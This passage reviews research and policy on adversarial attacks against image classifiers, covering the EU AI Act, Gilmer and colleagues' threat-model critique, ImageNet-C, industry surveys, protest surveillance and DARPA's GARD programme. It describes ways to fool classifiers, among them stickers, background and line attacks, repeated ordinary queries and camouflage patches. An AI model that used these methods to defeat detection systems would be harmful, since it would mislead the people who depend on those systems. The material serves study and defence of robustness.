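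Binding rules are still in preparation. EASA published its first formal proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the consultation was to last three months and that a second proposal in 2026 would incorporate the general framework into the rules for particular parts of aviation. EASA presents the first proposal as a response to the European Union's AI Act, specifically its chapter on requirements for high-risk systems.

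### Article 15 and the NIST taxonomy

Article 15 of the AI Act names adversarial examples explicitly. The European Commission's *Article 15* page summarises the duty as an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life. The Act requires, "where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" several kinds of attack, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". This is the broad definition from the first section, which mentions neither small changes nor an original image.

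These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force that July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as some kinds of biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The Act leaves aircraft and cars to their own regulators, who must take its requirements into account when they write new rules. Article 15 therefore applies only indirectly to the altered stop sign, researchers' favourite example.

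A small-norm certificate could count as one preventive measure under Article 15 for a system whose attackers can make only tiny digital changes. It would not protect against a sticker, patterned glasses or tampered training data, and it does not help detect or respond to an attack. The article also sets no required level of robustness. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) compare the article's wording with the research literature and find shortcomings that technical standards and agreed measurement methods would have to address. One difficulty is that machine-learning researchers use "robustness" to mean resistance to both attacks and accidental changes in the data, whereas the Act covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity and errors and faults under robustness.

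In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started with vocabulary. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks on AI systems, including evasion and poisoning, and the known ways to limit them. For evasion, it discusses adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification, along with the loss of accuracy and added computing time that each brings. Its abstract says it aims to help later standards by "establishing a common language". NIST calls the guidelines voluntary, so they don't require developers to obtain a robustness certificate or give legal status to those who have one.

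## The dispute over whether the security reasons were realistic

By 2018, papers on defences routinely warned that small changes to images endangered real systems. Gilmer and colleagues at Google and Princeton asked who would carry out such an attack. The group included Ian Goodfellow, one of the inventors of the fast gradient sign method. They criticised only papers that defend against restricted changes and give security as the reason. They exempted research on generalisation and biological vision, and older work on spam, malware and network intrusion.

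### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they are free to submit to the classifier.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change: a given picture, altered so that nobody can tell it from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving change: a given picture, altered in any way that keeps its content | Someone streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
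| Non-suspicious input: anything that looks genuine to a person | A banned visitor in disguise passes face-recognition cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input: anything that carries the required content | A spammer gets some advertisement, in any form, past a filter |
| Unconstrained input: anything at all | A thief unlocks a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

People watching a pirated boxing match want the attack to succeed, so they put up with odd cropping or a wide border. Pirates already make changes like these, and some film a television screen. Someone who posts intimate pictures to harass a person has similar freedom to alter them, because the victim only has to remain recognisable.

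For the first row, the researchers looked for a real product or service that someone could attack only with an indistinguishable change, and found none. Attackers often benefit from subtlety, since it can delay discovery or make an attack easier to deny. But an attacker whose subtle change fails can try a more visible one or start from another picture.

Yet well over fifty defence papers used nearly the same rules, which come closest to the first row. The attacker receives a picture drawn at random from the data and may change it only within a perturbation budget. Many of the papers did not state these rules clearly, so Gilmer and colleagues partly inferred them from the experiments. They knew of no applied work that had used the rules to secure a real system.

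### Easier ways to do the same harm

The paper includes a photograph of a stop sign lying on the ground. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of another sign. None of this requires knowledge of machine learning, and knocking over the sign works against every model, in any light and from any angle. The sticker attacks on stop signs took far more effort and expertise. Signs also blow down in storms, and people wear T-shirts with road signs on them, so a self-driving car has to stay safe when its sign detector is wrong.

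The comparison slightly favours the critics. Drivers notice a missing sign and may report it, whereas stickers that look like graffiti could stay up for weeks and affect only automated cars. But the stickers have this advantage because they look like ordinary vandalism, and that doesn't require the small changes the defence papers studied.

Gilmer and colleagues raised similar objections to other popular examples. A forger who makes a bank's computer misread a cheque still has to get past the teller who later compares the image with the transaction. A driver who alters a number plate to confuse a traffic camera may only cause a person to review the photograph, while a clear spray that makes the plate unreadable would defeat both the camera and the reviewer. Patterned glasses might fool a face-recognition system at a guarded entrance, but a good prosthetic mask could fool the guard as well.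 Malware authors can rewrite or encrypt whole programs, so they have no reason to limit themselves to a few changes.

### Attacking with ordinary pictures

The critics also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker alters nothing and submits ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. If the classifier's ordinary error rate is e, and the pictures are independent, the average number of tries is

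1/e.

An attacker who submits unmodified images until one is misclassified needs 20 tries on average against a classifier with a 5% error rate, and about 8 against one with a 13% error rate. These are roughly the error rates of the ordinary and the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues. Within ten tries, the attacker has about a 40% chance of success against the ordinary network and a 75% chance against the adversarially trained one. Most of the defences for image data that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed did not reduce error on unmodified images, and many made this attack easier by increasing it.

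The attack works only if the attacker can keep trying and doesn't mind which picture gets through, so it doesn't help someone who wants to post one particular photograph. But the critics pointed to users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog, who met both conditions. They fooled the app with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume, presumably without any training in machine learning, and posted its mistakes on Twitter.

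Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about this attack, and his view appears in a separate subsection of the paper. He argued that the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and whether they transfer to other models. The fast gradient sign method produces one change for each picture, out of a vast number of possible changes, and that change fools most undefended models. An attacker who uses the method therefore doesn't have to wait for a picture that the model happens to misclassify.

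He proposed choosing a model by estimating how often attackers will appear. Suppose that a defence raises accuracy on attacked inputs by G percentage points and lowers it on ordinary inputs by L. If a share a of all inputs are attacks, and every mistake costs the same, the defence is worthwhile when a × G is greater than (1 − a) × L, or

a > L/(L + G).

Compared with an ordinary network, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues is about 7.9 percentage points less accurate on clean pictures and, if the ordinary network fails on every attacked picture, about 45.8 points more accurate on attacked ones. The defence therefore improves overall accuracy only if more than about 15% of inputs are attacks. Goodfellow's own example was adversarial logit pairing (ALP), a defence he had helped to invent, for which the threshold was 7.1%. Other researchers broke ALP that year, so its true threshold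 must be higher. His method is still sound, but it needs an estimate of the share of inputs that are attacks, which neither he nor his co-authors had measured.

### Backgrounds and lines

The critics, Gilmer and colleagues, also tested the strongest defence then known for MNIST digits, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Nobody had broken it while changing each pixel by at most 0.3. The critics ignored this limit and required only that the digit stay readable, as someone posting forbidden pictures would.

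Their first attack changed only the background, which they defined as every pixel more than two steps from any pixel brighter than 0.7. This reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. Their second attack drew a line across the digit in a random direction. It used no information about the network's weights, yet it needed a median of only six queries to find an error.

A larger perturbation budget would not solve this problem. The background changes were so large in every norm that a budget wide enough to include them would also include pictures of other digits, and the network could not be required to give them all the same label. The designers never claimed protection against such changes, so the result doesn't refute them, and the critics themselves call it unsurprising. But it does show that a high score under the usual rules is little evidence of robustness against a less restricted attacker.

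### The toy problem

The usual rules came from research with aims other than security. Gilmer and colleagues write that much of the work on adversarial examples grew out of the discovery that small changes to images cause large mistakes, "with no security motivation attached". They cite the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues and several later studies that were not about security either.

By their account, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy chose changes with small norms in 2014 as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. Someone normally has to label new pictures before a classifier can be tested on them, but a slightly altered picture can keep its original label, so a program can test the classifier on any number of altered pictures without human help. They hoped that a solution would carry over to harder problems. But the best methods trained directly against the small-norm measure,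 and the resulting robustness did not seem to extend to other kinds of attack.

This account appeared four years after the event, in a paper where Goodfellow and his co-authors criticised how others had used the idea. But it fits the 2014 paper's emphasis on reducing ordinary errors.

Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers either to study realistic attackers or to give a different reason for studying small changes. As a model for security work, they cited a spam filter that D. Sculley and colleagues designed to resist the deliberate misspellings spammers were using at the time. They added that the best defence may lie outside the classifier. For example, a phone can measure the depth of a face as well as photograph it, and a website can ban a user after the first forbidden upload. Goodfellow added in a footnote that work on small norms could still be useful basic research and might later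 benefit security. The 2019 guide to evaluating defences accepted that the reason for the work should determine the test, and DARPA also complained about simplistic measures.

### Birds and bicycles

Two months after the criticism appeared, Goodfellow and five others proposed a contest without a perturbation budget in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown et al., 2018). They wanted classifiers that never make a confident mistake, because such classifiers would protect against accidents as well as attacks.

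The task was to tell birds from bicycles. People can do this reliably, and ordinary classifiers already scored perfectly on unaltered test pictures. A defender's program could answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. To stop programs from always abstaining, the rules required correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of unaltered pictures. Attackers received the program's code and weights and could submit any picture. They won if the program named one object and every human judge agreed that the picture clearly showed the other.

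The contest used human judges instead of a norm-based limit on how much an attacker could change a picture. Without that limit, the organisers could no longer assume that an altered picture kept its label, so people had to look at each successful attack. This made the contest slower and more expensive than an automatic test, and the rules limited each team to ten submissions a day. The first defence to survive for 90 days after the organisers put a prize on it would win half the prize money.

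A warm-up with three fixed attacks came first. Two altered pixels without using gradients, and the third rotated and shifted the picture. Brown and colleagues expected some entrants to tailor their programs to these attacks, and planned to open the full contest only once defenders could convincingly beat all three.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) trained a network on the 30,000 bird and bicycle images and considered attacks that included rotation, resizing and more than 17 kinds of common corruption. But *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) called unrestricted attacks relatively under-explored and explained two of the difficulties. Without a norm, it is hard to compare the strength of two attacks fairly, and it isn't clear what a proof of robustness would have to show.

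### Snow, fog and blur

ImageNet-C tests how reliable a classifier is when there is no attacker. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) describe it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 kinds of damage to the ImageNet test pictures, including noise, motion blur, snow, fog and heavy JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. A first version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), came out in the same month as the criticism, so the criticism did not lead to the benchmark. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite Gilmer and colleagues in the 2019 paper and thank Gilmer for suggestions.

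For each kind of damage, the benchmark adds up a network's error rates at the five levels and divides the total by the total for AlexNet, the network from 2012. The mean corruption error is the average of these ratios over all 15 kinds, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate network, scores 76.7.

A network that makes fewer mistakes on clean pictures will usually make fewer on damaged ones too, so a second measure counts only the errors that the damage adds. Suppose an old network gets 40% of clean pictures and 80% of damaged ones wrong, while a new one gets 20% and 62% wrong. The new network's corruption error is 62/80, or 77.5%. But damage adds 42 points to its error rate and 40 to the old one's, so its relative score is 42/40, or 105%. ResNet-50's actual relative score was 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that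 resistance to damage itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet.

They also made short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame. When an object gradually changed size, a network called ResNet-18 switched its label between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time, though nobody had chosen the frames to fool it.

A defence that failed against attackers could still improve reliability, which complicates the argument about whether failed defences were wasted effort. ALP, the defence in Goodfellow's example, no longer protected against determined attackers, but it reduced the rate of label changes by 41% on small versions of these sequences.

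### From random noise to small attacks

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that research on attacks and research on damaged pictures were largely about the same errors. Suppose that a classifier with a flat boundary mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies of a picture, where the noise has standard deviation σ. The nearest error then lies at an L2 distance of

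d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ),

with Φ⁻¹ as in the formula for randomized smoothing. If σ is 0.1 and the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, d is 0.1 × 2.326, or about 0.23. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy lies 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54, from the original. The nearest error is therefore about 24 times closer than the noisy copies.

Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues measured how far the networks depart from the formula. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which a network got 1% of the noisy copies wrong, then used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. On several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction for most pictures. The adversarially trained MNIST network was an exception, because it resisted small attacks better than an ordinary network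 but did no better in noise.

They also used a theorem that holds for classifiers of any shape. If a classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, with μ below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within a distance of −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) from an error. In the example, at least half would lie within 0.23 of an error. A classifier can therefore resist small adversarial changes to noisy copies only if it classifies almost all of the copies correctly.

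This gave designers a simple way to check a defence without inventing an adaptive attack: they could measure its accuracy in noise. The failed ImageNet defences that Ford and colleagues examined, including JPEG compression and random resizing, had not improved accuracy in noise either. Accuracy in noise also matters for security, because if a classifier has a 1% error rate in noise, an attacker needs only about 100 random attempts on average to cause an error.

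The two kinds of robustness are still not interchangeable. Adversarial training helped with noise and blur, but it reduced accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% on pictures with a severe change of contrast, which a car's camera would meet in ordinary use. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) notes that ImageNet-C contains no rotated, shifted or partly covered pictures, and mentions earlier results in which networks withstood random noise but remained vulnerable to attack. The formula allows for such results, since reducing the error rate in noise from 1% to 0.01% would increase the distance to the nearest error only from 0.23 to 0.37.

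### What companies feared and what attackers did

The critics had judged the threat mostly by thinking through examples. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations that would have to defend themselves, including ten cybersecurity firms, five healthcare organisations and four government bodies. Each organisation could name one attack that would harm it most.

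| Most harmful attack | Answers |
|---|---|
| Poisoning of training data | 10 |
| Theft of the model | 6 |
| Recovery of private data from the model (model inversion) | 4 |
| Hidden backdoor in the model | 4 |
| Finding out whose data trained the model (membership inference) | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |
| Physical adversarial examples | 0 |

The answers add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations, so the counts are not exact. The interviewers suspected that poisoning came first because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post abuse. They also noted that none of the organisations seemed to make cars or drones, which may explain why none named physical attacks. The interviews recorded what people feared, but only five organisations reported a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to work on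 them. One security analyst said the subject "looks futuristic" and worried more about phishing emails.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) describes a study of 72 participants in which Franziska Boenisch and colleagues also found that people who build machine-learning systems put functionality first and knew little about threats to security and privacy. Low awareness could mean that the threat is small or that companies are unprepared for it.

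Records of attacks are better evidence, and Kumar and colleagues called for a shared catalogue of them. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that already catalogued ordinary cyberattacks, later published one called ATLAS. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed the ATLAS case studies, along with well-known papers that claimed to be practical, and found several reasons why many of them do not demonstrate a real risk. In some, a successful attack would not have given a real attacker what they wanted. In others, academics had attacked a working product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it.

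Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) stated their conclusion in their paper's title, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. The work began after a July 2022 seminar that opened with a survey of practitioners, and its evidence includes an analysis of a 2021 anti-phishing contest. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that the researchers could not identify an attacker who had computed gradients, which is a more cautious claim than the title makes. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites them for the lack of concrete evidence of such an attack in network intrusion, and adds that simple changes made without knowledge of the model are more practical.

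This is weak evidence that such attacks never happen, since criminals don't publish their methods, and a defender who finds a successful input usually can't tell how the attacker found it. Gradient tests can also be informative about attackers who don't use gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) acknowledges that the attackers it considers might not use gradients, and supposes that they would instead try random changes and keep the best, which is a slower version of the same search.

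It is unclear whether an outsider could carry out the published attacks on image classifiers. According to *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, a 2025 workshop paper, recent studies reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but the attacks worked less well on commercial cloud services because the studies had made several common mistakes. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) points out that an attacker also has to defeat the whole system around the model.

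The records support the critics on small calculated changes to images, since there seems to be no well-documented criminal case involving them. But the records do not show that image classifiers are safe from deliberate deception. Spammers and video pirates have fooled automated filters for years with changes that anyone can see.

### When the attacker is a protester

Both sides of this dispute assumed that the defender deserved protection. Albert, Penney and colleagues questioned that assumption in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020). Their group included the security writer Bruce Schneier and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who had led the Microsoft interviews. The group asked "safe from whom?" about a programme DARPA announced in 2019 to make machine learning safe and impossible to deceive.

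Albert and colleagues' main example is face recognition. Employers, landlords and police usually operate these systems, and the people in front of the camera often cannot refuse them. The systems can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. In computer security terms both are attackers, and a defence that stops one also stops the other. Albert and colleagues mention EqualAIs, a project that alters photographs so that software is less likely to detect the faces in them. A photographer could use it before posting pictures of a demonstration.

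The photographer comes closer to the case missing from the first row of the critics' table than any criminal they considered, because a news picture should look unaltered to its readers. But even the photographer could make a visible change instead, simply by blurring the faces.

Albert and colleagues also describe how an arms race could leave protesters worse off. In their scenario, protesters cover their faces, and the state adopts software that recognises partly covered faces. The protesters try clothing with adversarial patterns, and the state uses a published toolkit to make its software robust. When the protesters turn to patterned glasses, the state identifies them by their irises or the way they walk instead. The researchers admit that the scenario may seem far-fetched, and they offer no case of protesters using such glasses. But the software for each of the state's steps already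 existed in research papers or public toolkits.

Their argument implies that the value of a rise in robust accuracy depends on who operates the system and who is in the pictures. On a phone with face unlock, the improvement helps protect the owner against a thief. On a police camera, it helps the police identify people who want to avoid identification, including those who have done nothing wrong. Average accuracy over test images doesn't distinguish between these cases.

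The doubts about practicality apply to protesters too. Someone who wants to avoid identification has to fool every camera they pass, often without knowing which software it uses, and a single clear frame may be enough to identify them. *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning* (2021) says that many practical and ethical problems must be solved before people could rely on adversarial examples against surveillance. It also describes a shop that sells clothes with prints that set off automatic number-plate readers and fill the operator's database with junk, which doesn't require the wearer to go unnoticed.

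Albert and colleagues recommend that vendors refuse to sell to governments with poor human-rights records or to help customers harden a system against protesters. They took these proposals from campaigns against commercial spyware, and concede that such voluntary measures have had limited success in stopping governments from abusing spyware.

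## Military money and programmes, to 2026

When Albert and colleagues asked "safe from whom?", they had in mind GARD, a programme that DARPA announced in February 2019 to protect machine learning from deception. Armies are interested in the subject because they want software that can find hidden vehicles, and they want to hide their own vehicles from the enemy's software. But GARD came too late to have started the research on adversarial examples. It was announced fifteen years after the first paper on attacking spam filters and five years after the pictures that AlexNet labelled "ostrich".

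### Who employed and paid the first researchers

Other military bodies could have supported the work earlier. The table lists the authors' employers for ten early papers. One of these papers, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, describes gradient attacks against digit and PDF classifiers. Biggio, Corona and colleagues published it in 2013 and reposted it in 2017.

| Paper | Where the researchers worked |
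|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues, 2004 | University of Washington |
| Barreno and colleagues, 2006 | University of California, Berkeley |
| Biggio and colleagues, 2013 | Universities of Cagliari and Tübingen |
| Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | Google, New York University, University of Montreal, Facebook |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | Google |
| Papernot and colleagues, 2015 (the attack on a few pixels) | Pennsylvania State, Wisconsin and Carnegie Mellon universities, US Army Research Laboratory |
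| Carlini and Wagner, 2016 | University of California, Berkeley |
| Sharif and colleagues, 2016 | Carnegie Mellon University, University of North Carolina |
| Eykholt and colleagues, 2017 | Universities of Michigan and Washington, Berkeley, Stony Brook, Samsung |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology |

Only one of these employers is military, but the armed forces also funded some of the university research. The Army Research Laboratory sponsored the work of Papernot and colleagues under an agreement on cyber security, and employed one of the six researchers. The Air Force also appears to have been one of several funders of Carlini and Wagner's attack.

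The earliest papers had other backers. Dalvi and colleagues thank only the Sloan Foundation, a private charity that had given one of them a fellowship. Barreno and colleagues received money from the civilian National Science Foundation and from the research agency of the US Department of Homeland Security, which isn't part of the military. The regional government of Sardinia supported the Cagliari researchers. Google employed three of the seven people who wrote the 2013 paper on image networks and all three who wrote the 2014 one. The National Science Foundation later helped fund both the research on sticker attacks on road signs and the work on adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues.

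The US Army was paying for research on attacks by 2015, well before GARD. Its money supported one of the groups that did most to turn a scientific curiosity into a security problem, but that funding came after both the spam research and the discovery in image networks. Even with Army support, Papernot and colleagues ran non-military experiments, attacking classifiers of handwritten digits, and wrote about driverless cars.

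Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's information office, said in an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies that the agency may pay to set up a research community where it sees a gap in military technology (*The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*, 2024). But a community was already studying adversarial examples when DARPA called for proposals in 2019. In that call, DARPA described a "rapidly proliferating field" with dozens of published attacks and defences.

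### What military advisers had heard

In January 2017 JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, published a study of AI for the Defense Department. It found that progress in deep learning had neglected the qualities that engineers need in a critical system, including reliability, ease of maintenance and resistance to attack. This complaint was broader than the one about altered pictures, because an army also has a problem if it can't predict how a network will respond to an unfamiliar scene that no enemy has tampered with.

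The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to study AI and defence, delivered its final report in 2021. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the commission acknowledged that companies and researchers had documented evasion, poisoning and model-copying attacks on AI. It also recommended that the Defense Department encourage its offices to adopt commercial AI for business processes, which would expose the military to some of the weaknesses those companies had reported.

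Officers worried mostly about trust. The magazine quotes Lt. Gen. Mary O'Brien, then in charge of the US Air Force's cyber policy, on AI that helps people make decisions. If an enemy could introduce uncertainty anywhere in that process, she said, "we're kind of dead in the water". On this view, an attack needn't succeed often if knowing it could happen makes soldiers stop relying on the system.

### The GARD programme

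DARPA introduced its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme to the public in a 2019 press release, *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence*. The agency wrote that alterations to a stop sign had tricked machine learning "used by a self-driving car" into reading a 45 mph speed limit, and that in a real attack the car would accelerate through the sign. This must be the sticker experiment by Eykholt and colleagues, which involved no self-driving car. DARPA was repeating a mistake that had been circulating since August 2017.

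Hava Siegelmann, the first manager of GARD, said in the release that the programme should prevent "the chaos that could ensue in the near future" once attacks had matured. Six days later, DARPA set out the technical case in its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019). DARPA argued that researchers were caught in an arms race that attackers were winning, and that many had become pessimistic about defence. It singled out adversarial training as promising because it works against any attack within the chosen perturbation budget. The drawbacks were that training was slow and didn't protect against changes that the chosen norm doesn't cover. Gilmer and colleagues had raised much the same objections the year before.

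DARPA gave the programme three aims:

1. a theory of what makes a system vulnerable or defensible,
2. defences that work against broad classes of attack, and
3. a way to test defences in realistic scenarios, to find out which one suits a given situation and the computing power available.

For the third aim, a government evaluator would write scenarios, each with its own threat model and limits on what attacker and defender could do. DARPA planned three phases over four years, the first with single sensors, the second with several cameras or microphones, and the third with combinations such as a camera and a depth sensor. At least one scenario in each phase had to take place in the physical world, while the others could be digital or simulated. All defenders had to work on still images and on either sound or video. The images had to come from collections on the scale of ImageNet, because DARPA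 thought much earlier work had used data too simple to be informative.

Two of GARD's rules fit poorly with what researchers had learned about testing. DARPA listed attackers who can only send queries among the capabilities for the second phase, and attackers with full knowledge among the "increased" capabilities for the last. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume full knowledge from the start. GARD would also rely "exclusively on published attacks". Teams could not use its money to invent new ones, though the builders of the testbed would adapt published attacks to the scenarios. A year later, Tramèr and colleagues showed how much more damage a tailored attack can do. The strength of GARD's tests would therefore depend heavily on how freely the testers interpreted "adapt".

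DARPA barred any organisation that won a contract for a defence from also working on the testbed, so that different people built the defences and tested them. This dealt with a common fault of the earlier papers, in which usually only the designers of a defence had tested it.

Surprisingly for a military programme, DARPA excluded attacks on military or other government systems from GARD, along with any extension to military data sets. It called GARD basic research on the limits of machine learning "under general adversarial assumptions", and the scenarios were not to imitate any particular military system. Because of this choice, universities and companies could publish their results and share their code. But a good score in GARD therefore doesn't show that a targeting system or a surveillance drone would withstand the same attack.

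DARPA also excluded general robustness to noise, reasoning that an attacker can reliably produce inputs that would almost never occur by chance. Yet elsewhere in the same document it said that it wanted systems to withstand the disturbances they meet in real operation. At about the same time, Ford and colleagues were arguing that errors in random noise and small adversarial changes largely reflect the same problem, which would make the two hard to separate.

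### Two scores and what they demanded

DARPA calculated its main scores from four accuracy figures:

- N, with no attack and no defence,
- P, under attack with no defence,
- B, under attack with an existing defence as the baseline, for instance that of Mądry and colleagues, and
- M, under attack with the new defence.

The first score, the Defense Figure of Merit, is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence recovers:

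(M − P)/(N − P).

The second, called Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense, compares the recovery with what the baseline achieves:

(M − P)/(B − P).

Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate when nobody attacks it and 10% accurate under attack. The baseline defence raises accuracy under attack to 40%, and the new one raises it to 50%. The attack lowered accuracy by 80 points and the new defence recovers 40 of them, so the first score is 40/80, or 0.5. The baseline recovers 30 points, so the second score is 40/30, or 1.33. A perfect defence would have a first score of 1, and any second score above 1 means the new defence beats the baseline.

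(DARPA listed a further figure, N − M, and described it as the accuracy that a defence restores. It is really the accuracy that the defence fails to restore, 40 points in this example. DARPA did warn that a weak attack makes this figure look good.)

The targets rose steeply from phase to phase. Each cell gives the first score and then the second.

| Type of data | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
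| Images | above 0.3 and 1.3 | above 0.7 and 2 | above 0.95 and 3 |
| Sound and video | above 0.3 and 1.3 | above 0.7 and 10 | above 0.95 and 100 |

Public results on CIFAR-10 give an idea of how ambitious the targets were. An ordinary network of the kind that Mądry and colleagues used gets 95.2% of unaltered pictures right and almost none under attack. Their adversarially trained network gets about 44% right under AutoAttack with the usual budget of 8/255, and the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues got about 74% in 2024. The newer network would score 74/95.2, or 0.78, on the first measure and 74/44, or 1.68, on the second. It would have met both targets for phase 1 and the first of the two for phase 2, five years after the programme was announced.

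On this data, no network could meet the targets for phase 3. A first score of 0.95 requires about 90% robust accuracy, roughly where Bartoldson and colleagues expect both people and very large networks to level off. A second score of 3 would require 3 × 44%, or 132%. A defence that recovers all the lost accuracy scores (N − P)/(B − P), so it can exceed 3 only if the baseline recovers less than a third of the loss. For sound and video, where the target was 100, the baseline would have to recover less than 1% of the loss.

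GARD's own tests did not use CIFAR-10, and a baseline designed for faint noise might do very badly against something like a sticker on a real object. A second score of 3 is possible in that case, but it depends heavily on how poor the baseline is. If the baseline recovers 2 points of an 80-point loss, a new defence that recovers 8 points has a second score of 4, but its first score is only 0.1 and the system is still nearly useless. DARPA set targets for both scores, which guards against rewarding a defence only for beating a poor baseline.

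DARPA's standard for passing a defence is also somewhat unclear. Scores vary with the sample of inputs, so DARPA asked that each target be "in the 90th percentile" of the results. Read literally, this would let a defence pass if it reached the target on only the best tenth of the samples. DARPA more likely wanted the defence to reach the target on nine samples out of ten. It also planned to consider the computing time and energy a defence used, and noted that a defence could exceed its target and still be impractical.

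### Armory and the transfer to the Pentagon's AI office

In December 2021 the GARD teams released their tools to the public. DARPA (2021) described four of them.

- Armory, the testbed, runs a defence against known attacks in a chosen scenario and makes it possible for others to repeat the test exactly.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a library of attacks and defences that existed before GARD. IBM had developed it, and the programme extended it. Armory takes many of its attacks from this library.
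- APRICOT is a set of photographs of printed adversarial patches in real surroundings, for testing object detectors.
- Google's self-study repository contains "test dummies", defences that its makers know to be broken. Each represents a common idea, and researchers practise on them by working out why they fail.

The test dummies are relevant to the rule about published attacks. DARPA acknowledged that researchers often believe a defence covers many attacks, but then find that a slight variation defeats it. People can use the test dummies to learn to look for such variations, which a testbed with a fixed library of attacks can't teach them.

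Bruce Draper, who managed GARD by then, compared the release to the way cryptographers let everyone try to break their ciphers. In January 2022 he told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the tools were for the military, other parts of government and the private sector, and that a related programme would focus more on military needs. This publicity probably explains why some reports misdate the programme's start. ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with security clearances, wrote that DARPA had announced GARD in January 2022, nearly three years after the actual announcement.

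DARPA passed some of the tools and defences to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which spreads the use of AI across the armed services. In the March 2024 CSIS interview, Turek said GARD had produced "state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise patterns and physical attacks, and that the office could adapt them to military uses. He again used the stop sign to illustrate the danger, along with a sticker that makes software mistake a tank for a school bus. He gave no scores, so it is hard to tell how close the defences had come to their targets. The transfer also doesn't establish that any fielded system uses them.

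GARD's funding was modest. *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (DefenseScoop, 2024) reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for the programme in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because it was ending. The same 2025 request included $310 million for AI Forward, DARPA's broader effort to develop trustworthy AI.

Turek gave CSIS two reasons for a military agency to pay for tools that anyone can download. He said that the commercial route is sometimes the most efficient way to get technology into the armed forces, since a company then pays for maintenance, and that an enemy could also attack civilian infrastructure. This is a plausible defence of GARD's exclusions, but GARD left it to a later programme to find out whether anyone could fool a military system in the field.

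### Patches on aircraft

Meanwhile, European researchers had begun to treat adversarial patches as camouflage. An army can throw a net over a truck, but aircraft and ships are too large to cover easily. In 2020 Ajaya Adhikari and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch applied research institute that does much defence work, proposed laying a patterned patch on top of an aircraft to hide it from a surveillance drone's detection software. They tested patches on overhead images, varying their size, number, position and conspicuousness. A patch covering only a small part of an aircraft could prevent the whole aircraft from being detected, and they concluded that patches were a realistic alternative to traditional camouflage.

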